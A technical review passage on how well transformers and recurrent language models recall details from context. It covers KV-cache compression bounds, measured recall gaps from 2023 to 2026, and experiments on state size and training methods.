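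Gated convolutions can provably solve the task with a number of weights roughly proportional to the text's length and a number of layers that grows as a power of the length's logarithm. The proof gives one solution and does not rule out smaller ones. The evidence that vector width must grow with text length comes from experiments. On texts of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the text had tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with 64-entry vectors.

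Arora and colleagues (2024) proved that a gated convolution with fixed filters needs at least $\log_2(2d)$ layers if the input represents each token by a binary code of *d* bits. For a vocabulary of 65,536, *d* is 16, so the model needs at least five layers. The bound does not grow with the length of the text, and it is weaker for longer, sparser codes.

### Compressing the key-value cache

Llama-3-70B's cache takes about 2.6 million bits per token by Singh's figure, although 16 bits are enough to identify one token among 50,000. A model could discard the cache without losing information if it kept the text and recomputed the keys and values at every step. A useful compression method has to produce the attention output from a smaller summary without this recomputation.

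Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that any method of computing attention over *n* arbitrary key-value pairs, where each key and value is a vector of *d* numbers, needs memory of at least order *nd* bits, provided that *d* is at least of order log *n*. The bound holds even if the output may have a constant relative error.

The proof uses a known result about communication. Alice has a table of *n* rows with *d* bits each, and Bob wants to know one of the bits. Alice doesn't know which one, and she may send Bob only one message. For Bob to succeed reliably, the message's length must be proportional to *nd*.

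Suppose that Alice has a method for compressing caches. She pairs each row of her table, as a value, with one of *n* nearly orthogonal keys that Bob also knows. She compresses the pairs and sends Bob the resulting memory. Bob multiplies the key for his row by a large factor and uses the result as the query. Softmax puts nearly all the weight on that row, so Bob can read his bit from the output. The compressed memory serves as Alice's message, so the lower bound on the message's length also applies to the memory.

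The same argument gives bounds for other designs, as in *Visual Autoregressive Transformers Must Use $\Omega(n^2 d)$ Memory* (2025). *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) applies it to tensor attention, which has a key for every pair of tokens. Storing only the short vectors from which the model computes these keys takes memory proportional to the text's length, but a quadratic amount of computation per token. The model generates faster if it stores the keys themselves, but this takes quadratic memory.

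### Exceptions to the cache bound

The proof by Haris and Onak needs attention sharp enough that Bob's key scores more than ln *n* above the others, which is 13.8 for a million pairs. For keys of 128 numbers and the usual length, the average lead is at most about 11.3, as explained in an earlier section, so a head without longer vectors or extra scaling may not be sharp enough for a million pairs. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, note that earlier theorems guarantee accurate compression for all inputs when the sharpness of attention is limited.

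Low-dimensional keys are another exception. When *d* is small compared with log *n*, the bound is of order $d\,e^d$ and stops growing with the length of the text. For *d* = 10, $e^d$ is about 22,000. There are only a limited number of clearly different directions in ten dimensions, so the keys in a longer text must form clusters. Haris and Onak show that SubGen, an existing method that summarises such clusters, comes close to this bound if the key and query vectors are not too long. At *d* = 128, $e^d$ is larger than the length of any possible text, so the exception does not apply.

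Sparse attention alone does not reduce the memory required. Almost every attention weight in the hard example is close to zero, but the pairs have to be stored before Bob chooses which one to ask for. Less memory is enough if the positions of the large weights are known in advance. For example, if a head compares its query only with the last *W* keys, memory of order *dW* is necessary and sufficient. This holds even if all the older values still contribute equally to the output, because a random sample is enough to estimate their average.

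### Predicting what later queries will need

Haverbeck and colleagues studied how much a method gains from knowing which queries are likely. They replaced a cache with *K* weighted pairs and measured the average squared error in the attention output. A method that knows the distribution of later queries can preserve the features of the cache that matter most for those queries, so only the remaining variation causes errors. If attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens, no method without this knowledge can guarantee an error more than a constant factor smaller than that of random sampling.

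Access to the queries matters even when the method only has to halve the cache. Suppose the cache holds 2,000 unrelated pairs and later queries will use only 1,000 of them. A method with access to the queries can keep exactly those 1,000, but a method without it will lose many of them. Haverbeck and colleagues proved that there are caches of 2*K* pairs on which every method that ignores the queries makes large errors for some query distribution, although each distribution on its own allows perfect compression to *K* pairs.

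They then tested Qwen3-32B on the longest documents in LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions. With the full cache of 130,944 entries per head, the model answered 37.0 per cent correctly. With 6,152 entries, about 5 per cent of the cache, their best method also reached 37.0 per cent, and random sampling reached 34.3 per cent. The difference is three questions out of 108, too few to rank the methods. But the result suggests that these questions rarely depend on a detail that only one cache entry holds.

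### Random strings and natural text

The copying bound assumes that all strings of tokens are equally likely, but natural text is much more predictable. Arora and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer to a perplexity of 7.26 on the Pile, a large collection of mixed texts. This corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random tokens. An ideal compressor based on this model could fit about 11,000 tokens of such text into the 32,000 bits that hold 2,050 random tokens.

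A model that answers questions about a text can save more memory by dropping details that nobody is likely to ask about. But some content is nearly random, and the counting bound applies to it almost unchanged. A list of 1,000 random ten-digit phone numbers contains about 33,000 bits, which is already too much for that state if the model may need to recall any of them later.

Trained models stay far below the counting bound, even on random pairs. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) compared how many pairs small recurrent models could recall with the maximum their states could hold. The best model, which used gated linear attention, reached about 0.04 per cent of that maximum. The paper attributes the gap to imperfect encoding and to the other information that a state must carry. The test sequences were also too short to fill such large states, at only 32 or 64 tokens,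 which kept the figure low.

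## The measured recall gap between transformers and recurrent models

The best recurrent models now predict ordinary text about as well as transformers of similar size, but they are still worse at repeating specific details from earlier in a text. This gap has narrowed since researchers measured it in 2023. In the most recent measurements, it is largest when the exact words that introduced a detail recur hundreds of tokens later.

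### Repeated rare word pairs, 2023

Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

For *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile and looked for the tokens on which the models without attention fell behind. They singled out tokens that complete a two-token pair that appeared earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. In a text that mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" could be such a token. The model can find the answer in the context but is unlikely to know the pair from training.

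These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention models and the others. The table gives the perplexities of four models with about 350 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

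Repeated rare pairs make up only 6.4% of tokens, but they account for the whole gap because RWKV does much worse on them. Its loss on these tokens is ln(3.82/1.98) = 0.66 nats higher than attention's, which adds 0.064 × 0.66 = 0.042 nats to its average loss. This is slightly more than RWKV's total deficit of 0.036 nats because RWKV does slightly better than attention on the other tokens.

An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted the repeated pairs better than a Hyena model twenty times its size, with a perplexity of 2.41 compared with 3.43.

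These gaps are now mostly of historical interest. Hyena and H3 are gated convolutions, and Arora and colleagues showed that RWKV, usually described as a recurrent network, can also be written as one. Newer recurrent models, whose updates depend on the content of each token, have much smaller gaps, but researchers still measure them by isolating repeated rare pairs.

### Copying and phone books, 2024

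Jelassi and colleagues had proved that transformers have an advantage at copying, and they tested whether it also appears in training. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model to learn the task. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did not learn to copy strings of this length, though it was also smaller, with 40 million parameters.

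In a second experiment, the models first learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly and then had to copy strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at a rate that depended on their position encoding. With Hard-ALiBi, the encoding used in the proof, copying remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

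To test how the transformer copied strings, Jelassi and colleagues planted a second copy of a short run of letters in each string, usually followed by a different letter. Accuracy changed little when the repeated run had up to four letters, but began to drop at five. The transformer therefore seems to find its place by matching about the last five letters, much as the theoretical construction does.

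The order of the information also mattered. In one lookup task, the models read a string, then a short run of letters from it, and had to write what followed that run. The models were trained on strings of up to 30 letters, and the recurrent ones did poorly on longer strings. When the run came first, which removes the need to store the whole string, the same kinds of recurrent model handled longer strings perfectly and outperformed some transformers.

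Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which were trained on the same data and had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at each size. But the smallest transformer was better than the largest Mamba at looking up a phone number in a list of names and numbers once the list had 70 or more entries. It was also much better at copying passages of natural text.

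Shuffling the words of these passages made copying harder for both, but especially for Mamba. The largest Mamba made errors on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so this result is consistent with a memory limit. But Jelassi and colleagues point out that the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the passages, so a shortage of bits alone does not explain the failure.

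On SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages, the 2.8-billion-parameter transformer and Mamba models did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba got worse faster as passages grew longer. This evidence is weaker because each passage length had only 50 questions.

### Recall, state size and speed, 2024

A larger recurrent state improves recall but takes more memory, which slows generation. In 2024, Arora and colleagues measured this trade-off with MQAR. They trained several types of model with states of different sizes on texts of 256 tokens with up to 64 key-value pairs, then tested them on texts of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs.

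Within each type of model, a larger state almost always meant better recall, but some types recalled far more than others at the same state size. Among the existing designs, Mamba recalled the most with a small state, while H3 and Hyena did much worse. Softmax attention recalled every key-value pair, but its cache grew with the length of the text.

They also trained language models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. One was Based, their own design, which in this version combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens. The SWDE benchmark tests whether a model can extract a stated fact from a web page, and the FDA benchmark tests the same skill on documents about medical devices.

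| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |
| Perplexity on repeated rare pairs | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity on other tokens | 8.10 | 8.26 | 8.29 |
| SWDE accuracy | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| FDA accuracy | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Common-sense tests | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |

Mamba generated text 26 times as fast as the transformer, but this ratio depends heavily on the setting. In a separate test of models with 360 million parameters, Mamba was only 1.7 times as fast.

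Mamba's deficit on repeated rare pairs was also much smaller than that of the models in *Zoology*. At about 360 million parameters, its loss on these tokens was 0.17 nats higher than the transformer's, a quarter of RWKV's deficit in *Zoology*. Yet at 1.3 billion parameters, where the difference was only 0.12 nats, the transformer answered more than five times as many FDA questions correctly as Mamba. The gap almost disappears on common-sense tests, because their texts are too short to require much recall.

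### The same data at 8 billion parameters, 2024

Experiments on small models trained on little data might underestimate what recurrent models can learn. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) therefore compared a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They also trained the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens.

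After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 68.6 per cent on five common tests, slightly more than the transformer's 67.9. But on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored only 29.2 per cent, compared with 46.3 for the transformer. The gap almost disappeared when Waleffe and colleagues left the answer options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers, with Mamba-2 scoring 38.2 per cent and the transformer 39.2.

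Mamba-2 therefore stored about as much knowledge as the transformer but had trouble matching an answer to its multiple-choice letter. Bick and colleagues later traced this step to gather and aggregate heads. More training largely solved the problem, and after 3.5 trillion tokens the difference on MMLU was only 1.4 points.

On the phone-book task, the transformer answered almost every question correctly for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

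The wrong numbers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". These errors greatly lower a score that counts only fully correct numbers. A model that got each of ten digits right with an independent probability of 0.9 would get the whole number right only 35 per cent of the time.

The Mamba models did better when the prompt gave the name before the phone book, but they still fell behind the transformer well before 4,096 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues got a different result with recurrent models trained on the lookup task itself, which could ignore irrelevant text when the query came first. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, confirmed the weakness in the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2. When the name comes first, the model only has to remember one number, so the size of its state can't be the whole explanation.

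### What remains of the gap in 2026

Recurrent models have kept improving, and some now outperform transformers on general tests. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of its recurrent model scored 2.2 points higher on average than a transformer of the same size. An average like this can hide a weakness in recall, as the common-sense scores from 2024 did.

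In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto compared softmax attention with four modern recurrent layers: gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA. Their models had about 340 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models shared the same overall structure and differed mainly in the layer that mixes information between tokens, though some of the recurrent layers had slightly more parameters than others.

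Repeated rare pairs, defined as in *Zoology*, made up 1.7 per cent of the 16 million test tokens. On these tokens, the recurrent models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention's. On all other tokens, the differences ranged from −0.02 to +0.04 nats.

The share of 1.7 per cent is much lower than the 6.4 per cent in *Zoology*, partly because the Pile is more repetitive. Lindqvist and Orvieto counted 3.8 per cent in a public subset of the Pile with the tokenizer used for the 1.7 per cent figure, and 4.3 per cent with the tokenizer used in *Zoology*. The full Pile includes books and subtitles that the subset leaves out, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

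The 82 per cent figure from *Zoology* does not hold for these models either. By the rounded losses, repeated rare pairs account for about a fifth or less of the average deficit of DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention. KDA's small advantage on other tokens outweighs its disadvantage on the pairs, so it has no average deficit, and a comparison of average losses would not show its weakness.

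For DeltaNet and KDA, the deficit was several times larger when at least 512 tokens separated the two occurrences of a pair than when they were closer. Only one in six repeated pairs was that far apart, but these accounted for nearly half of each model's total deficit on all repeated pairs.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also examined second mentions of rare single tokens, to separate the effect of distance from that of the cue. If a text introduces "Dr Varga" and later repeats "Dr Varga", the token before the name is the same both times, as in the induction example. If the second mention is "when Varga", a model may still predict the name because it appeared earlier, but the preceding word does not cue it. The table shows how many nats higher the loss was for two recurrent models than for softmax attention.

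| Predicted token | Distance in tokens | Number of cases | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a repeated rare pair | 1–511 | 226,922 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Completes a repeated rare pair | 512 or more | 46,148 | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Rare token after a new word | 1–511 | 16,158 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Rare token after a new word | 512 or more | 3,541 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Rare token after the same word | 1–511 | 12,472 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
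| Rare token after the same word | 512 or more | 3,158 | +0.66 | +0.52 |

All the models predicted a second mention better when the preceding token was the same as at the first mention, but softmax attention improved most. At distances of 512 tokens or more, the four recurrent models trailed it by 0.52 to 0.85 nats after the same token and by 0.02 to 0.20 nats after a new one. A deficit of 0.52 nats means that a model typically assigns the right token 59 per cent of the probability that softmax attention assigns it, and a deficit of 0.85 nats means 43 per cent.

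Distance alone does not explain the gap. KDA was almost as good as softmax attention at predicting a distant name without an exact cue, and better when the name was closer. The recurrent models keep general information about what a text has mentioned, but they are worse at using a repeated word to find what followed it.

Other recent comparisons agree with this result. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) proposed a layer in which each query retrieves only the most recent exactly matching key, and compared it with softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet. On repeated rare phrases and a test that hides one fact in a long text, softmax attention did best and Gated DeltaNet was weakest at long distances. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) compared models with 374 million parameters, also trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Models with softmax attention scored highest on a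 set of six recall tests, ahead of every purely recurrent model, including KDA.

The difference is much larger in synthetic tests that overload a small state. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Direct access attention*, trained small models with equal numbers of parameters to recall between 8 and 512 random pairs. Softmax attention answered every query correctly. Linear attention answered 34 per cent correctly with 512 pairs, and a state space model did no better than chance with more than 32. Ordinary text, however, rarely requires a model to recall hundreds of unrelated pairs at once.

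### Quoting the words before the answer

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested whether the exact cue also matters when a model answers questions. All six of their tests put a document in the prompt, and four of them are question-answering tests. In the usual version of those four, the prompt ends with the question rephrased as an unfinished statement. For a question about the film *Labyrinth*, the statement describes the singer who played the Goblin King and stops before his name. In the second version, they replaced the statement with the four words that come just before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by".

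The table lists the tests by the typical length of their prompts.

| Test | Length in tokens | Softmax, usual prompt | KDA, usual prompt | Softmax, quoted words | KDA, quoted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4% | 34.8% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1% | 21.6% | 67.7% | 57.1% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2% | 49.6% | 84.0% | 70.3% |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7% | 29.4% | 65.8% | 36.7% |
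| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4% | 14.8% | 48.9% | 18.8% |
| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5% | 12.6% | 69.5% | 14.3% |

With the usual prompts, the two models did about equally well on the four question-answering tests, with KDA ahead on two. The quoted words helped both models, but they helped softmax attention more, which put it ahead on every test. Softmax attention already had a large lead on SWDE and FDA with the usual prompts. The prompts for those two tests already contain a close cue, because they name a field such as "director:" that often appears in the document in almost the same form.

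The models could have learned some of the answers in training, so Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced every occurrence of the answer in the document with random words. In the *Labyrinth* example, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". A model can only get such an answer from the document. They did this for 1,190 TriviaQA questions for which the four quoted words appeared only once in the document.

| TriviaQA, answer replaced | Softmax attention | KDA |
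|---|---|---|
| Gives the replacement, usual prompt | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Gives the original answer, usual prompt | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Gives the replacement, quoted words | 73.8% | 60.3% |
| Gives the original answer, quoted words | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The 2-point difference with the usual prompt is too small to mean much with this number of questions, but it grew to 13.5 points with the quoted words. With the usual prompt, both models also gave the original answer about as often as the replacement, although the document no longer contained the original. They gave the original answer at about the same rate without a document, so these answers probably came from their weights.

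The quoted words alone were not enough to guess the answer. When Lindqvist and Orvieto removed the document and left only the four quoted words, neither model exceeded 7.2 per cent on any test. The gain from quoting therefore comes from the document, which softmax attention uses more effectively.

In the replacement test, a model may find the replaced answer but not give it because it is absurd. This could explain why both models did worse on replaced answers than on the original ones. It is less likely to explain the gap between the models, since KDA trailed by about the same amount, 13.8 points, when the documents contained the original answers.

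The results also fit the effect of distance in ordinary text. With quoted words, KDA trailed by 10 to 14 points on the three tests with about 300 tokens, by about 30 on SWDE and Natural Questions, and by 55 on FDA. The tests also differ in other ways; for example, a form with many similar fields contains more wrong matches than an encyclopedia article. But the loss measurements show the same pattern within a single collection of texts, and they also separate exact cues from looser ones.

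The clearest remaining difference between these models is therefore exact lookup over long distances. It matters most when a text repeats the same wording, as in a form with named fields or a program with its own variable names. A question in new words depends more on whether the model can identify what to look for, and at 340 million parameters, softmax attention and the recurrent models have about equal difficulty with that. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this only at that size and after ordinary training, and the same recurrent layers recalled far more when trained directly on recall.

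## Whether state size or training causes the gap

Recurrent models may recall less than transformers because their states are too small, or because they do not learn to use those states well in ordinary training. The evidence supports both, depending on the length of the text. A pretrained DeltaNet could barely copy a passage of 4,096 tokens, but after training on copying, it got 99.8 per cent of the tokens right with a state of the same size. On much longer texts, the size of the state limits recall however the model is trained.

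### Recall with larger states

Zhang, who proved the earlier result on looped transformers, also measured how much state small gated linear attention models need for associative recall. Zhang varied one dimension of the state while keeping model width fixed. The table gives the smallest dimension at which a model answered 90 per cent of the queries correctly, over five training runs with different random starting points.

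| Pairs | Median dimension needed | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4–16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16–64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32–128 |

Softmax attention answered nearly every query correctly in all three cases. The recurrent models needed eight times as much state to store three times as many pairs, although three times as much should be enough by a count of bits. Luck in training explains some of the difference. With 16 pairs and a dimension of 16, two of the five runs reached 92 per cent, so the state was large enough, but the other three reached only 35 to 69 per cent.

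Larger states also help language models. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a recurrent network with a nonlinear update and compares versions that have different state sizes but about 410 million parameters each. Larger states raised average accuracy at retrieving information from real documents by up to 7 points.

Sieberling and colleagues made the state of Gated DeltaNet eight times as large by adding a second key. Average accuracy on six recall tests rose from 26.2 to 33.1 per cent at about 400 million parameters, and from 36.1 to 44.4 per cent at 1.3 billion. When they enlarged the state only after the main pretraining and then trained the models briefly, the smaller model achieved about half of this gain and the larger one 70 per cent.

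A transformer with about 400 million parameters scored 41.6 per cent on the same tests. Its cache takes 12.6 megabytes per thousand tokens, or about 29 megabytes for a typical document in FDA, the test with the longest texts. The enlarged Gated DeltaNet state takes 50 megabytes, so the recurrent model had more memory than the transformer but still recalled less. State size therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

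### One pair per 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how much a state can hold by training small models directly on MQAR. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and the models saw more pairs than they could recall. Models with 1,024 numbers in their state recalled about 32 pairs. The number of recalled pairs grew in proportion to state size, so each pair took about 32 numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each pair took about 36.

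The rest of the model mattered much less. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16, with the state size fixed. Each model saw one pair for every 16 numbers in its state, and most models recalled about half of the pairs. The main exceptions were narrow models with large states and some layouts with few heads and very unequal key and value lengths.

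From these results, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of their 340-million-parameter language models should recall about 3,600 pairs. Such a layer has eight heads with a 128 × 128 matrix each, or 131,072 numbers in total. They trained single layers of this size on longer and longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of the pairs, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

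Ordinary text requires far fewer lookups. At the rate measured in FineWeb-Edu, a text of 4,096 tokens contains only about 70 repeated rare pairs. A model can't predict which pairs will recur, so it has to store many more than 70. But the whole text has only 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the language model has 20 such layers.

### Bits stored per number

A value chosen from 4,096 possibilities contains 12 bits. At 32 numbers per pair, the state stores 12/32, or 0.375, bits per number. The larger vocabulary gives nearly the same result, with 14 bits over 36 numbers, or 0.39 bits per number. By the counting bound, a 16-bit number could hold 16 bits, so the trained models use about 2 per cent of that limit.

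Most of this difference comes from interference between pairs that share a matrix. Barnfield and colleagues proved a threshold that limits even the best possible matrix to about 0.72 bits per number for random pairs. The trained models reach about half that. Storing the numbers more precisely would hardly help, because the interference is much larger than the rounding errors.

Giorlandino and colleagues also optimised their matrix for all the pairs together. A recurrent layer can't do this because it has to write each pair as it arrives.

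The recall formula from Koren and colleagues, given earlier, estimates the probability that the plain sum gives a correct answer. Multiplying this probability by the number of pairs gives the expected number of correct answers, which rises to a maximum and then falls as pairs are added. For a single query, and without the small term $d_s$ in the denominator, the maximum for a state of *S* numbers is about *S*/32 for a vocabulary of 8,192 and *S*/36 for 32,768. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the same ratios.

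The agreement is this close partly by luck, since the formula is only approximate at these sizes and using the constant for several queries would lower both results by a fifth. Still, the agreement suggests that direct training brought these layers close to what a plain sum can hold, and that their low efficiency comes mainly from the storage method.

### State that training leaves unused

Some layers wasted much of their state. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers, each with a state of 131,072 numbers, to copy 4,096 random tokens. They used teacher forcing, so at each step of the copy the layer received the correct preceding tokens even if it had predicted them wrongly.

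| Layer | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention, one gate per head | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention, one gate per key coordinate | 2,738 |
| KDA | 1,988 |

The last two layers have a separate forget gate for each key coordinate. In KDA, 44 per cent of the coordinates lost half of their content in less than one token, as did 31 per cent in the other layer, so these coordinates kept almost nothing for later. Gates that kept everything would have made copying easier, and the layers with one gate per head learned to keep almost everything.

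Switching off KDA's decay after training cut its accuracy from 48.5 to 0.4 per cent, because the layer had learned to depend on the decay. KDA had the lowest average loss of the four recurrent designs on ordinary text, so a flexible gate can help with language and still make long retention harder to learn.

### Copying before and after practice

To see what models learn from ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet and softmax models a passage of text twice in a row. They counted how many tokens of the second copy each model predicted correctly, again with teacher forcing. Since a model can guess many tokens from the wording alone, they also tested each model on a single copy of the passage.

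With passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4 per cent of the repetition correctly and DeltaNet 56 per cent. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet barely exceeded the 50 per cent it reached without having seen the passage before. The softmax model fell to 33 per cent at this length because the passage and its copy together exceeded the length of the texts it had trained on.

Both models then trained on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Afterwards, DeltaNet copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and the softmax model made no errors. The softmax model's accuracy fell to 3 per cent at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's declined gradually to 62 per cent at 16,384. After further training on longer passages, DeltaNet reached 98 per cent at 16,384 tokens and 77 per cent at 32,768.

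The state stayed the same size, so lack of room did not cause the original failure. But copy training damaged the model's general ability. When the context held no earlier copy of the passage, DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one model can copy this well and still be good at ordinary text.

Training on ordinary text gives a model little incentive to learn exact recall. Repeated rare pairs are so few that closing KDA's gap on them would lower its average loss by only 0.002 nats. But softmax attention learned to copy when trained on the same text, so the weak incentive can't be the whole explanation. Exact recall must also be harder for recurrent layers to learn. Lindqvist and Orvieto cite earlier work suggesting that such layers favour recent tokens and select less sharply among distant ones.

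### Rewarding recall during training

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to strengthen the incentive while keeping ordinary language training. One was to copy stretches of text, averaging 64 tokens, to later points in the same context, so that about a tenth of the tokens were copies. This increased the share of repeated rare pairs from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent.

The other gave extra weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. During training, the model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with at most the last 512 tokens. If the full context makes the right token more than *e* (about 2.7) times as probable, that token's loss is multiplied by the ratio, up to a factor of five. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets three times the usual weight. If the model can't yet use a distant cue at all, the two predictions are the same and the token gets no extra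 weight, so the method only reinforces uses of distant text that the model has already begun to learn.

They applied these changes during the last 20 per cent of training, with the same number of tokens and steps. In the table, document extraction is the average of SWDE and FDA, and question answering is the average of the other four recall tests. The quoted-words column averages all six tests with prompts that repeat the four words before the answer. Perplexity is the average over two text datasets, LAMBADA and WikiText.

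| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Quoted words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 27.8 |
| KDA, repeated sentences | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, extra weight | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% | 29.7 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 81.5% | 32.8 |

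Repeated sentences helped most when the prompt quoted the document, and extra weight helped most with ordinary questions. Across all four recurrent designs, the two changes together raised document extraction by 18.5 points, question answering by 5.2 and perplexity by 2.0. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used both changes throughout KDA's training, document extraction reached 48.9 per cent and perplexity rose by only 1.8.

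With both changes, all four recurrent models also predicted distant repeated pairs slightly better than the standard softmax model did. That comparison favours the recurrent models because only they had the improved training, which also helped softmax attention. The recurrent models still trailed a softmax model that had the same training, but their deficit on these pairs was about 30 to 40 per cent smaller than before. In document extraction, KDA's deficit fell only from 31 to 26 points.

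Better training can therefore bring a recurrent model close to an ordinary transformer, but most of the difference remains when both are trained the same way. Each setting used a single training run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### Correct tokens but wrong answers

The improved models still often failed to write out a complete answer. In a test that required finding a number hidden in natural text, the KDA model trained with both changes throughout gave the full number in 99 per cent of cases at 2,000 tokens, 40 per cent at 4,000 and 97 per cent at 8,000. When it received the correct preceding digits at each step, its accuracy per token at those lengths was 100, 95 and 100 per cent.

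If the state were too small, accuracy should fall as the text gets longer, so a small state can't explain a failure only at the middle length. Small differences in the prompt also had large effects. When the prompt ended with a colon, the two changes lowered Gated DeltaNet's accuracy on the same task at 4,000 tokens from 72 to 4 per cent. When the prompt used the exact words that preceded the number, they raised it from 62 to 88 per cent.

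Long answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. When KDA had to return a long random identifier from a text of 8,000 tokens, it predicted 92 per cent of the tokens correctly with teacher forcing but wrote only 4 per cent of the identifiers without a mistake. Teacher forcing supplies the correct previous tokens at each step, so the model never has to continue from its own errors, as it does when it writes the answer itself.

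### Reading twice and gradual practice

*Just read twice*, a 2024 paper by Simran Arora and colleagues, proposed repeating the prompt, so that the model has already seen the question when it reaches the context a second time. This doubles the prompt text the model has to process. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, write that recurrent models closed most of the recall gap when the question came before the context. This doesn't settle whether state size or training causes the gap, because putting the question first lowers the demand on the state without making it larger or training the model to use it better.

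Birdie, a training method by Sam Blouir and colleagues, adds copying and other exercises to the training of state space models and uses rewards to guide that training.

Boesch and Wee's experiments show that recall can depend heavily on the training schedule. Small recurrent models of types that had recalled 32 pairs did no better than chance when they had to recall four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. A two-layer attention model solved this task perfectly. Training the same recurrent model on a schedule that varied the distance between the pairs and the query raised its accuracy from 2.1 to 100 per cent in the best case.

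Each training run either succeeded almost completely or failed. Varying the distance raised the success rate from one run in ten to seven in ten. With texts of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance grew at a fixed pace, and all six succeeded when it grew only while the model's accuracy held up. These models were tiny and the tasks artificial, but limited capacity can't explain the failures because the models had only four key-value pairs to store.

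### A transformer that never learned the task

*Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, October 2026) appears to reverse the usual gap. Larson trained a small DeltaNet variant to remember 32 new key-value pairs per text and return the value for a given key. With a state of 32 kibibytes, it answered 99.95 per cent of the queries correctly, and it was as accurate when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. A transformer with about the same number of parameters scored 2.8 per cent, slightly below the 3.1 per cent expected from guessing.

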